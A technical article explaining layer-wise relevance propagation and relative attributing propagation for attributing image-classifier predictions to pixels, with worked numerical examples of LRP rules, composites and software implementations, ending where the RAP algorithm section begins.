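# Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and relative attributing propagation (RAP) in convolutional networks

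## What a relevance map is meant to show

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and relative attributing propagation (RAP) are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier. Both take the score that a trained neural network computes for a class, such as "scooter", and distribute it backward through the layers to the pixels of the image. Each pixel's share of the score is its relevance, which is positive if the pixel counts towards the class and negative if it counts against it. A relevance map shows the relevance of every pixel in an image, usually as a heatmap with red for positive values and blue for negative ones. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015, and Nam and colleagues introduced RAP in *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019).

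### How a convolutional network classifies an image

Researchers developed both methods largely on convolutional neural networks. VGG-16 is a convenient example because its parts are few and simple. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) described its family of networks, and experiments in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) still use it. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. Before the first layer, a preprocessing step subtracts the average colour of the training images from every pixel.

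Most of the layers in VGG-16 are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across its input (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018, *Convolutional neural networks*). At each position, it multiplies each weight in a filter by the number beneath it, adds up the products, and then adds another number called the bias. The filters in VGG-16 cover 3 by 3 positions. The layer applies each filter across the whole image, so a filter that responds to vertical edges does so wherever they appear. The first layer has 64 filters and the last convolutional layer has 512, and each filter produces its own grid of results.

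Every result then goes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. A neuron is one such computation, and its activation is the number that comes out. With a_i for the activation of neuron i, w_ij for the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, and b_j for the bias of neuron j, the rule is

a_j = max(0, Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j)

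In the first layer, the a_i are the pixel values. The product a_i w_ij, written z_ij, is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. LRP and RAP are, for the most part, different ways of treating these products.

VGG-16 has five max-pooling layers that shrink the grids. Each keeps only the largest number in every 2-by-2 block, which halves the height and width, so the original 224 positions per side become 7 after the fifth pooling. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron has a weight for every neuron in the previous layer. The last layer has 1,000 neurons, one for each class in the ImageNet competition for which Simonyan and Zisserman built the network. These neurons' outputs, the raw scores called logits, do not pass through a ReLU and can be negative. The whole network has about 138 million adjustable parameters.

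A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. If S_c is the logit of class c, its probability is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Relevance methods normally explain a class's logit rather than its probability. A probability can also rise because the scores of the other classes fall, which is the reason Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for using logits when they searched for images that maximise a class score. Logits of 5 and 3, for example, give the same two probabilities as logits of 2 and 0. However, a wheel may raise the logits of "scooter" and "motorcycle" equally, and a map of the scooter logit will then include the wheel even though it doesn't help distinguish the two classes.

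Training sets the weights. The training objective, or loss, is usually cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. An algorithm called backpropagation works backward from the loss L with the chain rule of calculus and finds the derivative of L with respect to each weight. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

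w := w − α ∂L/∂w

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Simonyan and Zisserman took 370,000 such steps, each on a batch of 256 images from a collection of 1.3 million, and training one network occupied four graphics processors for two to three weeks. By the time anyone computes a relevance map, all of this is over. The weights stay fixed, the method does not need the correct label, and the object of study is how one image led to one logit.

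### Sensitivity and decomposition

Backpropagation also works with the weights fixed and the image as the variable. Simonyan and colleagues used it this way to make what they called saliency maps. For each pixel, they computed the derivative of the class logit with respect to each of the three colour values, dropped the signs, and kept the largest result. This result is the pixel's sensitivity, and a high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the logit a lot.

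A pixel's contribution to the current logit is different from the logit's sensitivity to that pixel. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", while the more basic question is "what makes this image a car?" Answering the basic question requires decomposing the entire logit into shares, one per pixel, that sum to it.

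A model with two inputs is enough to separate the two. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, consider a formula that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar in the second investment brings nearly ten times as much as another dollar in the first. Suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The predicted capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. The second investment ranks higher by sensitivity, which is the derivative, but the first ranks higher by decomposition, which multiplies the derivative by the amount invested. Both rankings are correct, but the derivatives are useful for deciding where to put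 another dollar and the products for explaining where the $115,000 came from.

The same difference appears in photographs. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares the two kinds of map for an image of the class "scooter". The sensitivity map had high values over stretches of empty street, because putting something like a motorbike there would raise the score. The LRP map had its relevance on scooter-like structures. This single photograph, chosen by a group that included several of LRP's inventors, illustrates the distinction but does not show that LRP divides relevance correctly.

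Terms vary across this literature. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and the products "global" attribution, although both concern a single input. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) uses "saliency" for the effect that an input actually has on the prediction, which the saliency maps of 2013 did not measure. The underlying distinction has stayed the same. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) still classes gradients as measures of local sensitivity and LRP as a method that splits a prediction into additive parts.

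The step from derivatives to products in the investment example works for any network whose derivatives one can compute. Multiply each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

This attribution is called gradient × input, and it is the natural baseline for LRP and RAP because it needs only one backward pass and one multiplication per input value. In a linear model without a constant term, the products sum to the output. Montavon and colleagues show that this also holds for ReLU networks without biases, so Sarpong and Commey (2026) are too strict in limiting it to linear models in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the output, and as long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network behaves as a linear function of the image.

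Biases break the sum. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give a very small case in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

An input of 0 gives an output of 0, and an input of 2 gives an output of 1. At 2, the ReLU is off and the function is flat, so the derivative is zero. Gradient × input is therefore also zero and attributes none of the output to the input, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 produced it. VGG-16 has biases throughout, so a method that accounts for its whole logit must also account for their contribution. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* does this by treating each bias as an extra node that receives relevance alongside the pixels.

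Gradient × input has two further weaknesses for images. First, it assigns no relevance to a pixel whose value is zero, and after VGG's preprocessing zero represents the average colour of the training images. A patch of that colour would be missing from the map even if the classifier depended on it. Second, its scores can jump suddenly. Montavon and colleagues give the example of max(x₁, x₂), where gradient × input assigns the entire score to the larger input. When the two inputs are almost equal, a tiny change can move the entire score from one to the other while the output barely changes. They make the same criticism of gradient-based explanations of deep ReLU networks in general, because derivatives can vary sharply between nearly identical images.

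### One neuron as an example

Even a single output neuron shows the difficulty that LRP and RAP have to address. For example, a neuron with no bias might receive input from four neurons with activations 2, 1, 1 and 1 and weights 1, 1, −2 and 0.

| Input neuron | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | | | 1 |

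A neuron's sensitivity is the derivative of the output with respect to its activation, which here equals its weight. Its contribution is gradient × input, or the weight times the activation. Neurons 1 and 2 have the same sensitivity, and neuron 3 has a larger one in magnitude. Neuron 1 contributes twice as much as neuron 2 because it is twice as active. Neuron 4 is also active, but its weight is zero, so its sensitivity and contribution are both zero. Switching neurons off one at a time confirms the contributions, since the output falls from 1 to −1 without neuron 1, rises to 3 without neuron 3, and stays at 1 without neuron 4.

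So the contributions already decompose this one step, but a single share can exceed the whole output. Neuron 1's share is 2, twice the output of 1, because positive contributions of 3 and negative contributions of −2 mostly cancel. In a deep network, each of the four neurons must divide its share among the neurons below it, where more contributions cancel, and individual shares can become much larger than the score they are supposed to explain. One can keep the negative contributions in full, dampen them, or leave them out, and each choice produces a different map from the same network and image. The rules in the LRP family differ on this point, and RAP, which ranks neurons by their influence, treats negative contributions in yet another way.

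### Why a map is hard to check

Several maps may be available for one prediction, but nobody knows what a network trained on photographs really used to make it. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, imagine a tumour classifier whose positive X-ray images all happen to have a small cross at the bottom. The network will classify by the cross, so a correct map highlights the cross, and a viewer who expects to see the tumour will call it a bad map. Ancona and colleagues note more generally that a strange map may come from an error of the model or an error of the method, and that people prefer explanations that match their expectations. According to *Feature salience* (2026), a map that matches expectations is also weak evidence that the method works, since the informative part of an image, such as a lesion in a brain scan, often stands out visually,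 and a method may highlight it for that reason alone. Some errors can still be detected without knowing the right answer. If a map stays the same after somebody replaces the network's weights with random numbers, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) are therefore somewhat too pessimistic when they write, in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, that an explanation of a deep network can be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell".

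The evidence about LRP and RAP is therefore mostly indirect. Mathematicians can prove some properties of the rules. Researchers have also compared maps with outlines that people drew around objects, and with artificial images whose answer is known in advance. They have deleted the pixels with the highest relevance and measured how far the score fell, and they have changed the class or the weights to see whether the map changed. Others have used maps to look for faults in working classifiers, or trained networks with relevance maps in the loss. Much of this work concerns LRP alone.

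## How LRP divides a prediction among the pixels

LRP starts at the output of a trained network. It gives the neuron for the class being explained a relevance equal to its logit, and gives every other output neuron zero. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, works through an example with VGG-16 and a photograph of a castle. The logit for "castle" is 11.03, ahead of "church" at 9.52, so the "castle" neuron starts with a relevance of 11.03 and the other 999 start with zero. LRP then passes the relevance back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels.

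Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined LRP by two requirements, which many different formulas can meet. Let R_j be the relevance of neuron j, and let R_i←j be the part of it that goes to neuron i in the layer below. Then

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

The first equation requires the parts of a neuron's relevance to sum to the whole. The second defines a neuron's relevance as the sum of all the parts it receives from the layer above. Together they guarantee conservation, which means that the total relevance is the same in every layer and the pixels' relevance sums to the logit.

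Conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. Bach and colleagues give the counterexample of a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. In the four-neuron example from the previous section, the contributions are 2, 1, −2 and 0, and the output is 1. The rule would assign relevances of 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, which sum to 1, so relevance is conserved. But neuron 3, which lowered the output by 2, would get as much positive relevance as neuron 1, which raised it by 2.

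### Division in proportion to contributions

The simplest rule that respects signs is LRP-0. It divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j, where z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

For the four-neuron example with a relevance of 1, the shares are 2, 1, −2 and 0. They equal the contributions only because the neuron's relevance equals its output. In lower layers, a neuron's relevance also depends on how it affects the layers above. If the same neuron counted against the class and had a relevance of −1, the shares would be −2, −1, 2 and 0. Neuron 3 would then have positive relevance because it reduces the output of a neuron that counts against the class.

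LRP-0 keeps all the negative evidence, so it also keeps the cancellation described in the previous section. In the example, it divides a relevance of 1 into shares whose magnitudes add up to 5, and in a deep network the resulting map is noisy. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that using LRP-0 in every layer of a ReLU network gives the same map as gradient × input, so it is just as sensitive to erratic derivatives.

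### Damping the cancellation

Bach and colleagues proposed two alternatives. LRP-ε adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

LRP-αβ divides positive and negative contributions separately. With a superscript + for the positive part of a quantity and − for the negative part,

R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

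Here z_j⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions and z_j⁻ is the sum of the negative ones. Settings are named by their parameters, so LRP-α2β1 means α = 2 and β = 1. Bach and colleagues wrote the formula with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, which makes β equal to −1 for the same setting. The sign of β in a paper therefore depends on which convention it uses.

LRP-γ came later, and Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, credit it to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It enlarges the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ and then divides in proportion:

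R_i←j = a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_i a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) · R_j

The table applies these rules to the four-neuron example with a relevance of 1. The last column gives the sum of the shares' absolute values, which measures how much cancellation each rule passes to the layer below.

| Rule | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Sum | Sum of magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
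| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 1.43 | 0.71 | −1.14 | 0 | 1 | 3.29 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The parameter ε shrinks all of a neuron's shares by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The shares shrink more when the contributions are weak or largely cancel. With ε = 0.25, a neuron whose contributions total 10 passes on 98% of its relevance, while a neuron whose contributions total 0.1 passes on only 29%. Most of the relevance that reaches neurons like the second one disappears, which makes the map sparser. Relevance is therefore no longer conserved, as the sum of 0.8 in the table shows. Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all the relevance.

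LRP-α1β0, also called the z+ rule, ignores negative contributions. No share exceeds the relevance being divided, so the maps are smooth and stable. But if the logit is positive and every layer uses this rule, no pixel can have negative relevance, so the map cannot show which pixels counted against the class.

LRP-α2β1 restores negative evidence by assigning twice the neuron's relevance to the positive contributions and −1 times that relevance to the negative ones. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) reports that β = 1 makes heatmaps sharper. However, the total magnitude of the relevance can triple in each layer, so ten layers could multiply it by up to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, if positive and negative shares never cancelled. This growth may be why Montavon and colleagues found that α2β1 worked well on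 CaffeNet, a fairly shallow network, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

Another odd property of the αβ formula is that it assigns the negative contributions as a group −β times the relevance, however small they are. If neuron 3 contributed −0.01 instead of −2, the output would be 2.99, and α2β1 would assign neuron 3 a relevance of −2.99. LRP-γ avoids this because it puts all the contributions over one denominator. With γ = 1, the same neuron would get about −0.005. Setting γ to zero gives LRP-0, which keeps negative evidence in full, and as γ grows the rule approaches LRP-α1β0, which ignores it.

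### Denominators near zero

Each of these rules divides by a sum that can be zero or close to it. Suppose the contributions are 2, 1 and −2.99, which total 0.01, and the neuron has a relevance of 1. LRP-0 then assigns 200, 100 and −299. With ε = 0.25, the shares are about 7.7, 3.8 and −11.5. The problem is usually smaller in practice because the rules above make a hidden neuron's relevance proportional to its activation, so a ReLU neuron with an activation of 0.01 usually has little relevance to divide. To avoid dividing by zero when the sum is exactly zero, Montavon adds 0.000000001 to every denominator.

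The z+ rule is undefined for a neuron without positive contributions. If the neuron's bias is zero or negative, the neuron is inactive and has no relevance to divide, so adding a tiny number to the denominator solves the problem. If a positive bias alone keeps the neuron active, its relevance can go only to the bias. LRP-α2β1 has a different problem with a neuron that has no negative contributions. The positive contributions still receive twice the neuron's relevance, and nothing offsets the excess unless the software handles this case separately.

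A more serious failure occurs at the output, where logits can be negative. Suppose neuron 3 contributed −4 instead of −2, so that the logit is −1. LRP-0 still correctly assigns the neurons their contributions of 2, 1, −4 and 0. LRP-α1β0 divides the −1 among the neurons with positive contributions and assigns −0.67, −0.33, 0 and 0. This makes the two neurons that support the class appear to oppose it and gives no relevance to the neuron that does oppose it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that this inversion can affect every relevance score in earlier layers.

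### Pixels

LRP-αβ and LRP-γ are designed for inputs that are zero or positive, as the outputs of a ReLU are. Pixel values after preprocessing can be negative. For an input of −1 and a weight of 1, for example, LRP-γ would enlarge a negative contribution instead of a positive one. The z^B rule replaces them in the first layer. It uses the lowest value l_i and the highest value h_i that an input can take:

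R_i←j = (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_i (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) · R_j

The numerator equals (x_i − l_i) w_ij if the weight is positive and (x_i − h_i) w_ij if it is negative. In both cases, it measures how much more the input contributes than it would at its least favourable value. If the four inputs of the example were pixel values between −2 and 2, the numerators would be 4, 3, 2 and 0, and the shares 0.44, 0.33, 0.22 and 0. Neuron 3 has positive relevance here because its value of 1 lowers the sum less than a value of 2 would.

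Unlike gradient × input, z^B can assign relevance to a pixel of average colour. Montavon applies the rule to a network that recognises handwritten digits and also finds positive relevance on two horizontal bars of empty background beside a "3", where ink would probably have turned the digit into an "8". For VGG-16, he uses black and white as the bounds. The PyTorch version subtracts each colour's average and divides by its standard deviation, so the red values lie between about −2.12 and 2.25.

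Two other rules for the lowest layers ignore the pixel values. The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to squared weights, which gives 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 and 0 in the example, and it suits inputs without known bounds. The flat rule gives every input an equal share, here 0.25, so it shows which region a neuron takes input from but not which pixels in that region mattered. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compare maps of VGG-16 with the flat rule applied to no layers, to the three lowest convolutional layers, and to all convolutional and pooling layers, and the map becomes coarser with each extension. They advise against using the rule in fully connected layers, where every neuron takes input from the entire layer below and equal shares would erase all information about location.

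### Biases and lost relevance

Most networks have biases, and a bias is part of the total z_j but belongs to no input. Bach and colleagues show that under LRP-0 the inputs together receive

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

Adding a bias of 1 to the example raises the output to 2. If the relevance is also 2, the four inputs still receive 2, 1, −2 and 0, and the bias receives the remaining 1. A bias of −0.5 lowers the output to 0.5, but the inputs again receive a total of 1, so the layer below has more relevance than the layer above. Conservation in a network with biases therefore means that the relevance of the inputs and biases together adds up to the logit.

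There are several ways to deal with the bias's share. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading it over the neuron's inputs. Montavon and colleagues leave the bias out of the denominator of the z+ rule, so the inputs' shares sum to the full relevance. They also advise keeping biases at zero or below when training a network for use with LRP. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) adds a step that rescales the relevance after a layer to restore its former total. This does not correct how the relevance is divided among the neurons. If ε has removed relevance from weakly active neurons, for example, rescaling gives it to the remaining neurons in proportion to what they already have.

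### Convolution, pooling, normalisation and skip connections

In a convolutional layer, each neuron has a small set of inputs, and LRP divides the neuron's relevance among them as in any other layer. The filters overlap, so every input receives many shares. In the first layer of VGG-16, a colour value away from the edge of the image lies under nine positions of each of the 64 filters, so its relevance is the sum of 576 shares. A pixel's relevance is the sum of the relevances of its red, green and blue values.

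*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) explains that relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. The LRP rules use only the contributions to a neuron and the relevance already assigned to it. Bach and colleagues observe that the formulas therefore also work for activation functions without a derivative.

LRP can use different rules for max-pooling layers. Bach and colleagues use a winner-takes-all rule, which assigns all the relevance to the largest activation in a block because only that activation reached the next layer. Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing the relevance in proportion to the activations. For a block with activations 5, 4, 1 and 0 and a relevance of 10, the first rule gives all 10 to the largest activation, and the second gives 5, 4, 1 and 0. Winner-takes-all describes the computation more exactly, but its result jumps as suddenly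 as that of gradient × input when two activations are nearly equal, while the proportional rule's result changes gradually. Montavon's code for VGG-16 gets a similar effect to the proportional rule by treating each max-pooling layer as average pooling during the backward pass. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* keeps winner-takes-all.

Many networks newer than VGG-16 use batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. All four numbers are constant after training, so the layer is linear and can be merged with a neighbouring convolutional or fully connected layer. Samek and colleagues recommend doing this before running LRP. If batch normalisation subtracted 0.5 from the output of the example neuron and divided by 0.25, it would output (1 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 2. A single neuron with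 weights 4, 4, −8 and 0 and a bias of −2 computes the same number. LRP-0 then assigns 8, 4, −8 and 0 to the inputs and −2 to the bias, which sum to 2.

Merging batch normalisation into a linear layer does not change the function a network computes, but it can change the relevance map. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) identify batch normalisation as one of the components on which many explanation methods fail implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with identical outputs have identical explanations. They propose rewriting the network in a standard form before explaining it, a step called canonisation. Zennit, a PyTorch library introduced in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021), can merge batch normalisation into the linear layer before it. The merge is not always possible. In DenseNet, whose layers connect to many later ones, several normalisation layers share several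 linear layers, and LRP does not work correctly without a suitable canoniser, according to a Zennit discussion. Zennit's issue list also has a bug report from August 2023 about relevance lost from the bias in batch normalisation. Users who rely on conservation should therefore check the relevance sums.

Some older networks contain local renormalisation layers, which divide each activation by a quantity that grows with the squares of its neighbours. Early work on LRP passed relevance through these layers unchanged. Binder and colleagues instead approximate the layer by a linear function near the current activations. The normalised activation then keeps the sign of its relevance, while neighbours that suppressed it can receive relevance of the opposite sign, in proportion to their squares.

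Networks such as ResNet-50 also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past several layers and add it to their output. The proportional rule treats both terms of this sum as contributions with a weight of 1. If the layers produce 3, the skip connection carries −1, and the sum has a relevance of 2, the two branches receive 3 and −1. When the terms nearly cancel, the shares grow, as they do under LRP-0.

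### Four steps per layer

A programmer can carry out most of these rules with operations that neural network libraries already provide. Let ρ(w) stand for the modified weights, such as w + γw⁺ for LRP-γ. For each layer, Montavon computes

1. a forward pass with the modified weights: z_j = ε + Σ_i a_i ρ(w_ij)
2. a division: s_j = R_j / z_j
3. a backward pass: c_i = Σ_j ρ(w_ij) s_j
4. a multiplication: R_i = a_i c_i

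The sum in the forward pass also includes the modified bias. In the four-neuron example with γ = 1, the modified weights are 2, 2, −2 and 0. The forward pass gives 4 and the division gives 0.25. The backward pass multiplies each modified weight by 0.25, giving 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0. Multiplying these by the activations 2, 1, 1 and 1 gives the shares in the table, which are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and 0. Montavon's code omits the sign of z_j next to ε. This does no harm at a ReLU neuron without positive bias or γ, because such a neuron has relevance only when its total is positive.

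In a convolutional layer, the backward pass is the same operation that a library uses to compute derivatives. Montavon implements it by using PyTorch to compute the gradient of Σ_j z_j s_j with respect to the activations while holding s_j constant. Zennit overwrites the gradients of individual layers so that PyTorch passes relevance instead of derivatives. Computing a whole relevance map takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass, and Samek and colleagues say that a graphics processor can produce hundreds of maps per second.

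LRP gives every hidden neuron a relevance score, so one can also keep only the relevance that flows through a chosen neuron or filter and set the rest to zero. Montavon and colleagues use this filtering to separate parts of an explanation that overlap in the final heatmap.

### Different rules for different layers

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that in deep networks, LRP-0 and LRP-ε with a small ε produce noisy maps, while LRP-αβ produces clean maps that barely change with the class being explained. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, using LRP-α1β0 in every layer of VGG-16 highlights much the same areas for "Bernese mountain dog" as for "tiger cat". Practitioners therefore moved to composites, which use each rule where its weakness matters least.

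The fully connected layers near the output normally use LRP-0 or LRP-ε. These layers combine evidence for one class with evidence against another, and a rule that ignores negative contributions would discard much of what separates the classes. LRP-0 and LRP-ε also handle negative logits correctly. Only a few layers are involved, so little noise accumulates.

In the lower convolutional layers, the advice is to favour positive contributions with LRP-γ or LRP-αβ. Samek and colleagues argue that after so many nonlinear layers it is hard to tell whether an individual pixel helped or hurt the prediction, and more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels. The relevance arriving from the upper layers already contains class-specific information. If the rules in the upper layers assign negative relevance to a neuron that detects cat fur, LRP-α1β0 will carry it down to the fur. A composite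 can therefore show evidence against a class even when the rule in its lower layers creates no negative relevance of its own.

Montavon's composite for VGG-16 has four parts:

| Layers of VGG-16 | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | LRP-0 | – |
| Convolutional layers 8 to 13 | LRP-ε | ε = 0.25 times the root mean square of the layer's totals |
| Convolutional layers 2 to 7 | LRP-γ | γ = 0.25 |
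| Convolutional layer 1 | z^B | values of black and white |

In the resulting map of the castle, the building's outline has positive relevance, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left have negative relevance. The middle layers use LRP-ε to remove relevance from neurons with weak totals before the lower layers spread the rest over the image. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the same order, with LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle and z^B near the input.

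Zennit's *Attribution of Neural Networks using PyTorch* lists the ready-made composites that Zennit offers. "Plus" in their names stands for the z+ rule and "Box" for the z^B rule.

| Preset | First layer | Other convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonGammaBox | z^B | LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | LRP-ε |
| EpsilonPlus | z+ | z+ | LRP-ε |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | flat | z+ | LRP-ε |
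| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | LRP-α2β1 | LRP-α2β1 | LRP-ε |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | flat | LRP-α2β1 | LRP-ε |

The same rule name can refer to very different settings. The Zennit documentation gives a default ε of 0.000001 for EpsilonAlpha2Beta1, which only prevents division by zero and otherwise leaves LRP-0 unchanged. Montavon's ε is a quarter of the typical size of a layer's totals and removes a substantial amount of relevance. Readers therefore can't reproduce a paper's maps if it reports only that it used "LRP-ε" or "LRP".

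Advice also varies with the task. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest trying LRP-α1β0 in all hidden layers, mainly because it has no parameters to tune. They use it for a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes, where it outperformed a composite. But they acknowledge that it tends to be too unselective for ordinary image classifiers, and judging by the dog and cat photograph, it seems a poor default for comparing classes.

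This freedom to choose rules makes a convincing map weaker evidence of what the network used. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write that, before their own measurements, the case for composites rested on human observation alone. Someone who tries several settings and keeps the map that looks best may be choosing the one that fits their expectations rather than the one that shows what the network used. Montavon and colleagues recommend choosing rules by a measurable criterion instead, such as how quickly the score falls when one removes the most relevant pixels. The choice then depends on how well that criterion measures relevance.

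### Rules for operations

Zennit and similar libraries attach rules to layer types, or modules, such as "convolution" or "fully connected". A new type of layer needs a new rule, and an operation that a programmer writes between modules, such as the addition in a skip connection, may have no rule. DynamicLRP, released in December 2025 and described in *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), instead attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition, multiplication and convolution. PyTorch already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate derivatives, and DynamicLRP follows that graph backward from the output.

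PyTorch's computation graph stores only the values needed for derivatives. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to either term, so PyTorch keeps neither a nor b, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, at the addition and continues down the graph, recording each operation. When it reaches an operation whose output it can recover from stored values, it repeats the recorded operations in the forward direction to reconstruct the missing terms. It then divides the relevance at the addition and sends the shares down the paths it has already explored. Skip connections could stall this process, because the value needed at the addition may lie beyond an operation that is itself waiting for relevance from that addition. In such cases, DynamicLRP looks ahead for the value without passing on any relevance.

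Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 operations in DynamicLRP and checked them against 15 networks for images, text and sound. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the networks' graphs (99.92%), including all 90 in VGG-16 and all 339 in ResNet-50. Batch normalisation is one of the 47, so the user does not have to merge it into another layer first. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP processed about 22 images per second and used 2.3 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with about 29 images per second and 1.4 gigabytes for Zennit. DynamicLRP scored slightly higher than Zennit in a test that removes pixels.

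Coverage means that a rule exists for an operation, which is a weaker claim than that the rule divides relevance well. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias divide relevance by absolute value:

R_a = R_c · |a| / (|a| + |b|)

If the terms are 3 and −1 and the relevance is 2, the branches receive 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the proportional rule assigns 3 and −1. No share can exceed the original relevance, which is an advantage in networks with many skip connections. But the term that lowered the sum receives positive relevance, as neuron 3 did in the counterexample Bach and colleagues used to show that conservation is not enough.

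## How RAP ranks neurons by influence

Nam and colleagues developed RAP because of a pattern they saw in LRP-αβ maps. For a photograph of a dog, they propagated relevance through positive contributions alone, then through negative contributions alone. Both maps had large values on the dog. When LRP-α2β1 combined the two, most of the relevance on the dog cancelled. The remaining points were scattered, each with the sign of whichever contribution was larger there, and positive and negative points were often right next to each other.

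### Two neurons whose relevance cancels

*Relative Attributing Propagation* illustrates the cancellation with a drawing of two neighbouring layers, in which shades of colour represent activations and all weights have the same magnitude. A numerical example is easier to follow. Suppose neurons A and B in the lower layer have activations of 3 and 1, and both have a weight of 1 to neuron U and −1 to neuron V in the upper layer. Another neuron, C, keeps V active, and another, D, inhibits U. U then has an activation of 3 and V has an activation of 6. If both feed the logit with a weight of 1, the logit is 9, and U and V start with relevances of 3 and 6. LRP-α2β1 divides these relevances as follows.

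| Lower neuron | Activation | Weight to U | Weight to V | Relevance from U | Relevance from V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | −1 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

A receives the largest share of both U's positive relevance and V's negative relevance, and these cancel to leave it with zero. Nam and colleagues argue that A should have high relevance because it contributes heavily to the upper layer's activations. They write that LRP-ε and several other attribution methods have similar problems.

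Switching A off lowers U from 3 to 0 and raises V from 6 to 9, so the logit stays at 9. Zero is therefore the correct net effect of A on the logit, but it is a poor measure of A's influence inside the network, which RAP is designed to estimate. Nam and colleagues describe their idea as a change of perspective, from the sign of a contribution to a neuron's influence relative to its neighbours.

### The algorithm

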